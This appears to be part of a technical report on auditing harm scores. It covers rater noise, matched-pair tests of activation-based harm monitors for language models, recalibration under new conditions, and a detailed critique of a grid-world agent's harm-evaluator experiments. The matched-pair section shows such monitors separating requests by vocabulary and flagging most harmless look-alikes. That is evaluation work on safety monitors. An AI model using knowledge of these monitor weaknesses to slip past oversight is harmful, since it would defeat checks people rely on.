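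Adding raters reduces the noise in the mean rating, but a different population of raters could still have a different mean. If ratings of a prompt have a standard deviation of 30 points, the mean of three raters has a standard error of 17 and the mean of 100 has one of 3. The mean also doesn't show how much people disagree. A mean of 50 can come from a hundred people who all answered 50, or from fifty who answered 0 and fifty who answered 100. A harm score of 0.5 is calibrated in both cases, but in the second case no rater gave the prompt a rating near 50.

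An audit against human ratings should therefore report who the raters were and the spread of their ratings as well as the mean. It should also give the rank correlation separately for the cases on which most raters agree. Disagreement among raters doesn't excuse a poor ordering of those cases, whereas a poor ordering of disputed cases may reflect the raters as much as the model. Ratings of prompts are still a proxy for harm, since nobody in the study observed what anyone did with an answer.

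### Pairs that differ only in harmfulness

Harmful and harmless test cases usually come from different data sets, which differ in topic and style as well as in harm, so a model can separate them by topic alone. Matched pairs make this harder because both requests have the same topic and a similar form, but only one is harmful. For example, one request might ask for help deploying a piece of malware, and the other for help analysing it for an authorised investigation.

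*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested harm scores computed from the internal activity of five language models. Schwarz fitted each score on 100 harmful requests from one data set and 100 ordinary requests from another, and set its threshold to catch about 95% of a second sample of harmful requests. He then applied each score and its threshold, unchanged, to a main set of 70 matched pairs.

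| | Range over the five models |
|---|---|
| AUROC, separate data sets | 0.996–0.999 |
| AUROC, matched pairs | 0.701–0.860 |
| Pairs with the harmful request scored higher | 83–93% |
| Harmful requests in the pairs flagged | 94–100% |
| Harmless requests in the pairs flagged | 69–99% |
| Harmless requests in a general benchmark flagged | 0–1.2% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the unchanged threshold flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests in the pairs. A developer who had tested only on the general benchmark would have expected almost no false alarms. Moving the threshold doesn't solve this. When Schwarz chose a new threshold on some of the pairs and tested it on the others, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was still between 23% and 33%.

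The scores order requests within pairs better than the AUROC suggests, because a pair's topic raises or lowers both of its scores. Suppose three pairs score 0.9 and 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and 0.3 and 0.2, with the harmful request first. Every pair is in the right order, but the AUROC is only 0.67 because some harmless requests outscore harmful ones about other topics. A monitor scores requests one at a time and must use the same threshold for all of them, so the AUROC is more relevant here.

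Models that used only the words or letter sequences of a request had an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.987 on the separate data sets and 0.535 to 0.567 on the pairs. Vocabulary alone was therefore enough to pass the original test, so an AUROC of 0.99 on it is weak evidence that a score detects harm.

The language models' activity did contain the missing distinction. For three of the models, Schwarz trained new classifiers on some of the pairs, and they reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on the rest. However, a model that used only words reached 0.955 after such training. Language models had written the candidate pairs and may have given the harmless requests recognisable phrasing, so style could explain part of these scores. The classifiers still reached 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs, but language models had written those too.

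The labels come from manual review of every pair. In a blinded check, an automated judge agreed with them on 94.2% of the individual requests across all four sets, and leaving out the disputed pairs barely changed the results.

The robot maze scenes that differed only in the position of a block were the same kind of test. Matched pairs are worth building for whatever the score is most likely to confuse with harm, and not many are needed.

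### A recalibration map under new conditions

A recalibration map that was right for last year's data may be wrong for this year's. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this for a score computed from a language model's internal activity and used to judge whether a request is harmful. They fitted a Platt map on familiar data, froze it, and applied it to new kinds of input.

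The map worked well on familiar data, cutting the calibration error from 0.045 to 0.009 and moving the calibration slope from 0.545 to 1.019. AUROC on that data was 0.985. On four sets of new inputs, AUROC fell to between 0.778 and 0.858, and the calibration error of the raw scores rose to between 0.203 and 0.366. The map improved calibration on five sets of new inputs but did not restore it on all of them.

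On one further set, the frozen map raised the calibration error from 0.041 to 0.171, although the score ranked these inputs as well as the familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.987. The map likely overcorrected because the raw scores were less overconfident there, with a slope of 0.761. A map that corrects a slope of 0.545 to 1 would turn 0.761 into about 1.4 if it acts on the log-odds, and the slope after recalibration was 1.488.

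On three other sets, the scores ranked cases little better than chance, with AUROC between 0.50 and 0.52 and a calibration slope near zero. On another set, AUROC was 0.228 and the slope was negative, so the scores ran opposite to the labels, although Luo and colleagues attribute this partly to an artefact of the test. An increasing recalibration map cannot repair either failure because it keeps the scores in the same order. Analysts should therefore check the ranking first under new conditions, and if it is lost, the model needs retraining.

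### What a few new labels can repair

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that no method can guarantee good calibration by recalibrating from unlabelled new data without further assumptions. Suppose all new cases look alike, and either a quarter or three quarters of them have the label 1. The unlabelled data are the same in both situations, so any method must output the same score $q$. Since 1/4 and 3/4 are 1/2 apart, $q$ is off by at least 1/4 in one of them.

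Their experiments measure how well a few labels can recalibrate a model's scores. The language models they test judge whether an answer is correct, so the scores are probabilities of correctness, not harm, but the recalibration problem is the same. The main test covers eight judges and eight kinds of task. In each of 448 transfers, a judge moves from one task to another, and the researchers recalibrate its scores with either labels from the old task or 16 labels from the new one.

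| Recalibration | Calibration error | Transfers with a worse Brier score than before | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.393 | – | 0.611 |
| Platt, old task | 0.371 | 34% | 0.588 |
| Temperature, old task | 0.281 | 13% | 0.611 |
| Platt, 16 new labels | 0.257 | 12% | 0.599 |
| Temperature, 16 new labels | 0.254 | 9% | 0.611 |

Afrin and Shihab emphasise the contrast between 9% for temperature scaling with new labels and 34% for Platt scaling with old ones. That comparison changes both the scaling method and the source of the labels. Temperature scaling with labels from the old task reduces the figure to 13%, and the 95% intervals for 9% and 13% overlap almost completely. New labels clearly help Platt scaling, but with so few labels, fitting one parameter instead of two seems to matter about as much as where the labels come from.

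A calibration error of 0.254 is still large, though part of it comes from the small sample. Each transfer had only 24 test cases in four bins. With six cases per bin, even a perfectly calibrated score would show an error of around 0.15 if most of its values were near 0.5. The AUROC of 0.611 is the more serious problem, because it is only slightly better than chance and recalibration can't improve it.

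Better calibration doesn't guarantee better decisions at a fixed threshold. When Afrin and Shihab fitted a Platt map on all the other tasks and kept accepting answers that scored at least 0.5, the share accepted fell from 74% to 37%. The average penalty per decision, counting each answer not accepted as half a unit, rose from 0.507 to 0.728. After any recalibration, the threshold needs to be checked again against the penalties for misses and false alarms.

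Sixteen labels from a new setting are enough to fit a temperature, but too few to establish whether the score still ranks harmful cases above harmless ones. With eight cases of each kind, an AUROC of 0.8 has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.23, so its lower end is close to chance. A team that can collect 100 labels could fit the temperature on a few dozen and use the rest to test ranking and calibration. It could balance harmful and harmless cases as evenly as possible, then weight them to match their true shares in the new setting.

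## A worked audit: harm scores in one grid-world agent

REE (Recursive Ethical Engine) is a simulated agent that moves around a small grid, collects resources and tries to avoid hazards. Its developer, Daniel Golden, publishes his design notes and test results under the name Latent Fields. They suit an audit because he reports failed runs as well as successful ones, often with the thresholds they had to meet. However, they are one developer's reports on his own work in a toy environment, and they appear not to have been published in a peer-reviewed venue. In *What if harm avoidance were structural rather than learned?*, a post written for the forum LessWrong, he says he is a consultant psychiatrist, not a machine-learning researcher, and asks readers where he is wrong. The forum automatically rejected the post under its rule against writing with a language model, so it probably drew little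 criticism there.

### A gap of 0.0007

REE's harm evaluator originally computed a harm score from the agent's internal representation of the scene. In early runs, Golden tested whether REE could distinguish harm it had caused, for example by contaminating a cell, from harm that came from the environment. He measured this with a class gap, which he calls a "calibration gap". According to the *SD-004 + SD-005 Encoder Co-Design Specification*, the gap was 0.0007 when it should have been above 0.05.

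The specification's explanation is convincing. To work out its own part in a harm, REE predicts the next scene twice, once for the action it took and once for a different action, and compares the harm scores of the two predictions. The predictor had learned to give nearly the same scene for both actions, so the two harm scores were nearly equal. The predictor's loss was still tiny (0.0003 to 0.0005) because neighbouring scenes are so similar.

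A larger gap from the same period is harder to interpret. Latent Fields keeps a long file with the evidence for each design claim. One entry describes a gap of 0.027 as the strongest signal in a series of runs, while another describes a gap of 0.027 as an artefact of the loss function. Running the same test on an untrained network would have shown how large a gap can arise without learning.

### Harm and scenery in one representation

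Golden traced a group of failed runs to a shared representation, in which the same 32 numbers had to describe both the scene and how near the hazards were. In one of these runs, EXQ-044, the harm evaluator collapsed completely and gave every state a score of 0.5. Two operations on the shared numbers also damaged the harm signal.

One was a correction for the agent's own movement, in which REE subtracted the predicted effect of each step from the scene representation. Latent Fields' *SD-010* (2026) points out that this would lower the harm signal as the agent walks up to a hazard, which is the over-correction described earlier. In run EXQ-027b, the correction reduced the standard deviation of the harm scores from 0.108 to 0.008.

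Over-correction may not be the only problem, though. The correction didn't help or made things worse in two later runs, and Golden attributed this to an inaccurate predictor, which explained only about a third of the variance. A better predictor would remove less of the real signal by mistake, but it would make over-correction worse. Training several predictors of different accuracy and recording the harm score during an approach would show which problem dominates.

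The other operation was smoothing over time. REE mixed each new scene representation $x_t$ with the previous smoothed one:

$$z_t = \alpha\, x_t + (1-\alpha)\, z_{t-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, a one-step event appears at 30% of its true size, then at 21% and 15% in the next two steps. This is worse than ordinary compression because it can also change the order of the scores. One step after a hazard of size 1 ends, its trace is still 0.21, while a new hazard of size 0.5 produces only 0.15. A score that follows these numbers ranks the safe moment above the dangerous one. Golden raised $\alpha$ to 0.9, so a one-step event appears at 90% and drops to 9% in the next step.

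### A separate harm encoder

On 20 and 21 March 2026, Golden tested a new design. A small network, the harm encoder, receives its own input and passes its output to the harm evaluator. The movement correction doesn't apply to it. He trained it with squared error on proximity labels, and the claims file gives these results:

| Run | Pearson correlation with labels | Class gap | Other result | Criteria met | Verdict |
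|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXQ-056 | – | – | Every output was 1.0 | – | Fail |
| EXQ-058b | 0.973 | 0.712 | Standard deviation of 0.417 | 5 of 5 | Pass |
| EXQ-058c | – | 0.036 | Dense hazards | 3 of 5 | Fail |
| EXQ-056c | 0.914 | – | – | 4 of 5 | Pass |
| EXQ-059c | – | – | About a tenth of the hazard contacts | 4 of 5 | Pass |

The gap of 0.712 is the mean score when the agent approaches a hazard (0.726) minus the mean score when nothing happens (0.014). The early gap of 0.0007 was about who had caused the harm, which is much harder to distinguish, so the two gaps are not comparable.

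Golden's account of the collapse in EXQ-056 isn't quite consistent. He attributes the collapse to a constant or saturated input, but credits the fix to training directly on proximity labels. A network with a constant input gives a constant output no matter how it is trained. Either the input also changed, or the lack of direct training had caused the collapse. The standard deviation of the input in the failed run would show which.

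EXQ-058c may have failed more because of the test than because of the encoder. Steps without a hazard event had a mean harm score of 0.629, which Golden attributes to the agent nearly always being close to some hazard. If so, the proximity labels on those steps were also high, and a high score was correct. An accurate score differs between event types by about as much as the labels do, so the gap in the labels would have been a fairer standard than a fixed 0.05.

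### Is the encoder copying its input?

The environment's program calculates the harm encoder's input, which is the hazard density in the agent's field of view, weighted by proximity. The encoder therefore doesn't have to recognise hazards, and its input is already very close to the definition of a spatial proximity label. If one of the input numbers is the density at the agent's own position and the label is the same quantity, copying that number gives a correlation of 1, and 0.914 would be a poor result. The raw-input baseline would show how much the encoder adds, but the published summaries don't include it.

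The harm evaluator reached a class gap of 0.037 in an earlier run, EXQ-026, whose observations had no hazard-proximity channels. In EXQ-029, another earlier run that did include them, the gap between approaching a hazard and ordinary movement was 0.239. The two gaps may not compare exactly the same events, but the evaluator seems to have improved mainly because its observations came closer to containing the answer.

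Golden's main purpose was to show that a separate pathway can carry a harm signal without interference from the scene representation, and copying doesn't undermine that. It does limit what the correlation shows about learning, because a robot with a camera has to find the hazards first, and these runs don't test that.

### What the correlation leaves open

Golden describes the result of EXQ-058b as strong rank ordering, based on a Pearson correlation and three mean scores that rise in the expected order: 0.014 for no event, 0.726 for approach and 0.987 for contact. Three random means would fall in that order one time in six.

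A high Pearson correlation doesn't require the encoder to tell a near hazard from a farther one. Suppose it only recognised the type of event and gave every step of that type the reported mean score. With made-up shares and labels, the data might look like this:

| Event | Share of steps | Labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0 | 0.014 |
| Approach | 30% | Evenly spread from 0.50 to 0.95 | 0.726 |
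| Contact | 10% | 1 | 0.987 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.98, higher than the reported 0.973, even though the score is the same throughout an approach. An agent already approaching a hazard could not use the score to choose a safer next step. Somers' D on the approach steps alone would show this.

It is also unclear whether the scores match the labels in scale. Given the correlation of 0.973 and the scores' standard deviation of 0.417, the calibration slope would be 1 if the labels had a standard deviation of about 0.43. The labels' actual standard deviation would be easy to report, along with the mean label for each type of event.

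### Tenfold fewer contacts

EXQ-059c is the most valuable of the three successful runs because it measures something close to the target harm. The agent came into contact with hazards about a tenth as often when the harm encoder was available during planning.

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of contacts. If contacts fell from 1,000 to 100 and were independent, a 95% interval for the reduction would run from about 8-fold to 12-fold. If they fell from 10 to 1, the data would be compatible with any reduction of 1.4-fold or more.

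The number of contacts alone is also not enough, because an agent that stands still touches few hazards. Golden warns in the claims file that training on harm avoidance alone leads to an agent that does nothing. A fair comparison needs the distance travelled and the resources collected. It also needs a second agent that moves towards the lowest raw hazard density, since that agent might avoid as many contacts without a trained encoder.

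In a later experiment, from April 2026, an agent that chose its moves by harm alone collected 0.14 units of benefit per episode, compared with 0.86 for random movement. Golden reports that the directed methods in that series also led to at least twice as much harm as random movement. He thinks that choosing one step at a time traps the agent near hazards. So whether a working harm score reduces contacts may depend on how the agent plans.

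### Two different figures of 0.914

The REE results report the value 0.914 for two different measures. In EXQ-056c, it is the Pearson correlation between the harm encoder's output and the proximity labels. In EXQ-195, it is the $R^2$ of a forward model that predicts the next harm representation from the current one and the action. The two results aren't equally good, because a correlation of 0.914 corresponds to an $R^2$ of only 0.84 even after the best linear recalibration.

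Latent Fields' *ARC-033* (2026) puts $\rho$, the correlation between neighbouring values of the harm signal, at about 0.9, so the persistence baseline already has an $R^2$ of 0.80. The share of the *change* that the forward model explains is approximately

$$R^2_{\text{change}} = 1 - \frac{1 - R^2}{2(1-\rho)} = 1 - \frac{0.086}{0.2} = 0.57$$

This is close to the $R^2$ of 0.641 for predicted changes that Golden reports from another run, EXQ-166e. The model therefore predicts more than persistence. But the estimate is sensitive to the correlation. If $\rho$ were 0.95, an $R^2$ of 0.914 would mean that the model explained only 14% of the change. The direct figure of 0.641 is more informative, and Golden deserves credit for measuring it. He redesigned the network to predict the change after noticing that earlier models just learned to copy.

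A forward model can predict changes well and still miss the effect of an action. EXQ-166a tested a forward model on raw observations with four seeds. Two seeds reached an $R^2$ of 0.925 and 0.885, and the other two 0.0. An agent that compares actions by their predicted harm depends on the difference in harm between the chosen action and an alternative. That difference was 0.0006, against a required 0.03, and it was near zero even for the two seeds with high $R^2$. In EXQ-166e, which passed, it was 0.005.

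The LessWrong post cites the $R^2$ of 0.914 as evidence that the harm signals work, but the run that produced this figure failed its main test. The gap between harm caused by the agent and harm from the environment should have been positive, but it was negative (−0.044) in all four seeds. Golden set this failure aside because he had not yet connected the comparison correctly. He may be right, and the post describes validation of the attribution method as still in progress. But a run with a faulty connection is a weak source for a main result, even if the fault is in another component.

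### A signal that fell as hazards increased

Golden later concluded that a single harm signal wasn't enough. Latent Fields' *SD-011* (2026) splits it into an immediate signal, which tracks how close hazards are now, and an accumulated one, which builds up over roughly 10 to 30 steps. The accumulated signal was supposed to be higher in more dangerous surroundings, but in a diagnostic run its raw input averaged lower with many hazards (0.131) than with few (0.197).

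The cause was that the environment divided the hazard density at the agent's position by the highest density anywhere on the grid. Suppose a hazard adds 1 to the density in its own cell and half as much with each further cell of distance. With one hazard next to the agent, the result is 0.5/1 = 0.5. With two more hazards in a row behind it, the density at the agent's position rises to 0.875, but the maximum rises to 2, so the result falls to 0.44. An encoder that reproduced this signal perfectly would have rated the more dangerous position as safer.

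Golden found the fault by comparing the signal between environments with known numbers of hazards, which is a simple check of the proxy against something closer to harm. The labels behind the correlations of 0.973 and 0.914 may have used the same division, so they are worth checking.

He is less careful when he concludes that the scene representation and the harm signal share no information. His evidence is that a network he trained to predict the signal from the representation reached an $R^2$ of 0, which shows only that this network failed to predict the signal. In another run, the scene representation was enough to distinguish contacts caused by the agent from those caused by the environment, with an AUROC of 0.999, so it evidently still contained information relevant to harm.

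### Pass marks and repeated runs

Some of REE's criteria are too easy to meet. The co-design specification requires a gap above 0.05 from the trained network but allows up to 0.10 from a random one. A random network with a gap of 0.09 and a trained network with a gap of 0.06 would pass, even though training had made the gap smaller. The criterion should require the trained network to beat a set of random ones by a clear margin.

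The threshold also changed. EXQ-026 was the test planned for this criterion in the specification, and Golden recorded a pass with a gap of 0.037 because the run used a threshold of 0.03. Two days later, EXQ-058c missed its threshold of 0.05 with a gap of 0.036. The scores in EXQ-026 had a standard deviation of 0.069. If the standard deviation within each class was similar, a gap of 0.037 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, which is better than chance but weak.

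A test of the movement correction normally counted only if the predictor reached an $R^2$ of 0.70. For one test, Golden deliberately lowered this threshold to −1 to see whether any correction would help. The predictor's $R^2$ was −0.249, which is worse than always predicting the mean, but he recorded a pass because the representation had become more selective for events. This improvement is a reason to doubt the measure of selectivity, because it came from subtracting such bad predictions.

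Loose criteria matter more when there are many runs. Latent Fields' *Roadmap* (2026) counts 51 passes, 123 failures, 22 errors and two unknown results by early April 2026, across all parts of REE, not just the harm scores. If a useless design has a 10% chance of passing, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one pass. Golden could measure the real chance by running untrained or deliberately broken agents through the same criteria. Of the runs that ended in a pass or a failure, 29% passed, which would be much stronger evidence that the designs work if broken agents passed 2% of the time than if they passed 20%.

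Golden attributes the many failures to aggressive experimentation on an unfinished system, and says he analysed each group of failures before moving on. This is a reasonable way to debug a program, but when a design has been revised in response to failed runs, a later pass needs to be confirmed with new seeds and unchanged criteria. The roadmap similarly requires repeated runs with matched seeds and at least one variant of the task before a first paper.

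The number of passes depends on the document, because the claims file lists EXQ-027b as a pass and the SD-010 note lists it as a failure. The claims file counts it as a pass partly because it confirmed that the movement correction damages the harm scores. Golden has also found that some repeated runs used the same seed and gave identical results, so they count as one. He corrected an automatic formula that had once given a claim a confidence of 0.951 and recommended promoting it, although one result counted against the claim, four were mixed and none supported it. He has also withdrawn passes, for example when two conditions that should have differed gave identical results.

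### Judging single events

The most useful change came after one run in which the three seeds produced 1, 156 and 2 hazard events caused by the agent. Latent Fields' *Self-Attribution Per Reafferent Stream* (2026) concludes that the average over all steps was uninformative. The event counts support this. If harm scores for these events have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of the three seeds' means has a standard error of about 0.16, more than three times the old threshold of 0.05. Pooling the events instead would give one seed 98% of the weight.

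By then, the method that compared the agent's action with an alternative had failed 28 times, and Golden retired it. The replacement predicts the harm signal for the action the agent takes, then calculates the difference between that prediction and the signal the agent observes. The new criteria examine this difference during approaches to a hazard, and compare events the agent caused with events it didn't. Golden also changed the environment so that external hazards can be scheduled, which makes it possible to collect enough events of both kinds.

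This is an improvement, because rare dangerous moments no longer disappear in an average over thousands of uneventful steps. But one criterion asks for a forward-model $R^2$ of at least 0.9, which is not very demanding when copying already gives 0.80. A threshold for predicted changes would be better. Golden also planned to apply the new criteria first to recordings from an earlier run. That takes little effort, but only new runs can confirm the result.

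The table below lists the evidence for the harm encoder and its forward model. Golden's experiment index is public, so readers may be able to recover some of the missing figures from the run files.

| Check | Evidence reported | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | One constant encoder, then a standard deviation of 0.417 | Results for each seed; standard deviation of inputs and labels |
| Order | Pearson correlations of 0.973 and 0.914; three event means in the right order | Somers' D overall, on hazardous steps alone and within episodes, with intervals |
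| Size | Mean scores for three types of event | Mean labels for the same events; calibration slope; reliability diagram |
| Baselines | None for the encoder | Raw hazard density; untrained encoders |
| Own movement | A design that keeps the correction away from the harm signal | Separate tests of turning or moving without approaching, and of approaching hazards |
| Predicted states | $R^2$ of 0.914, and 0.641 for changes; a difference between actions of 0.005 | Accuracy of the scores at several horizons; reliable differences between actions |
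| Target harm | About a tenth of the hazard contacts | Number of contacts; resources collected; an agent that uses raw hazard density |
| New conditions | A failed run with dense hazards | Scores compared with labels at several hazard densities |
| Repeatability | 51 passes, 123 failures and 22 errors across all of REE | Fixed criteria, new seeds, a second task and an independent replication |
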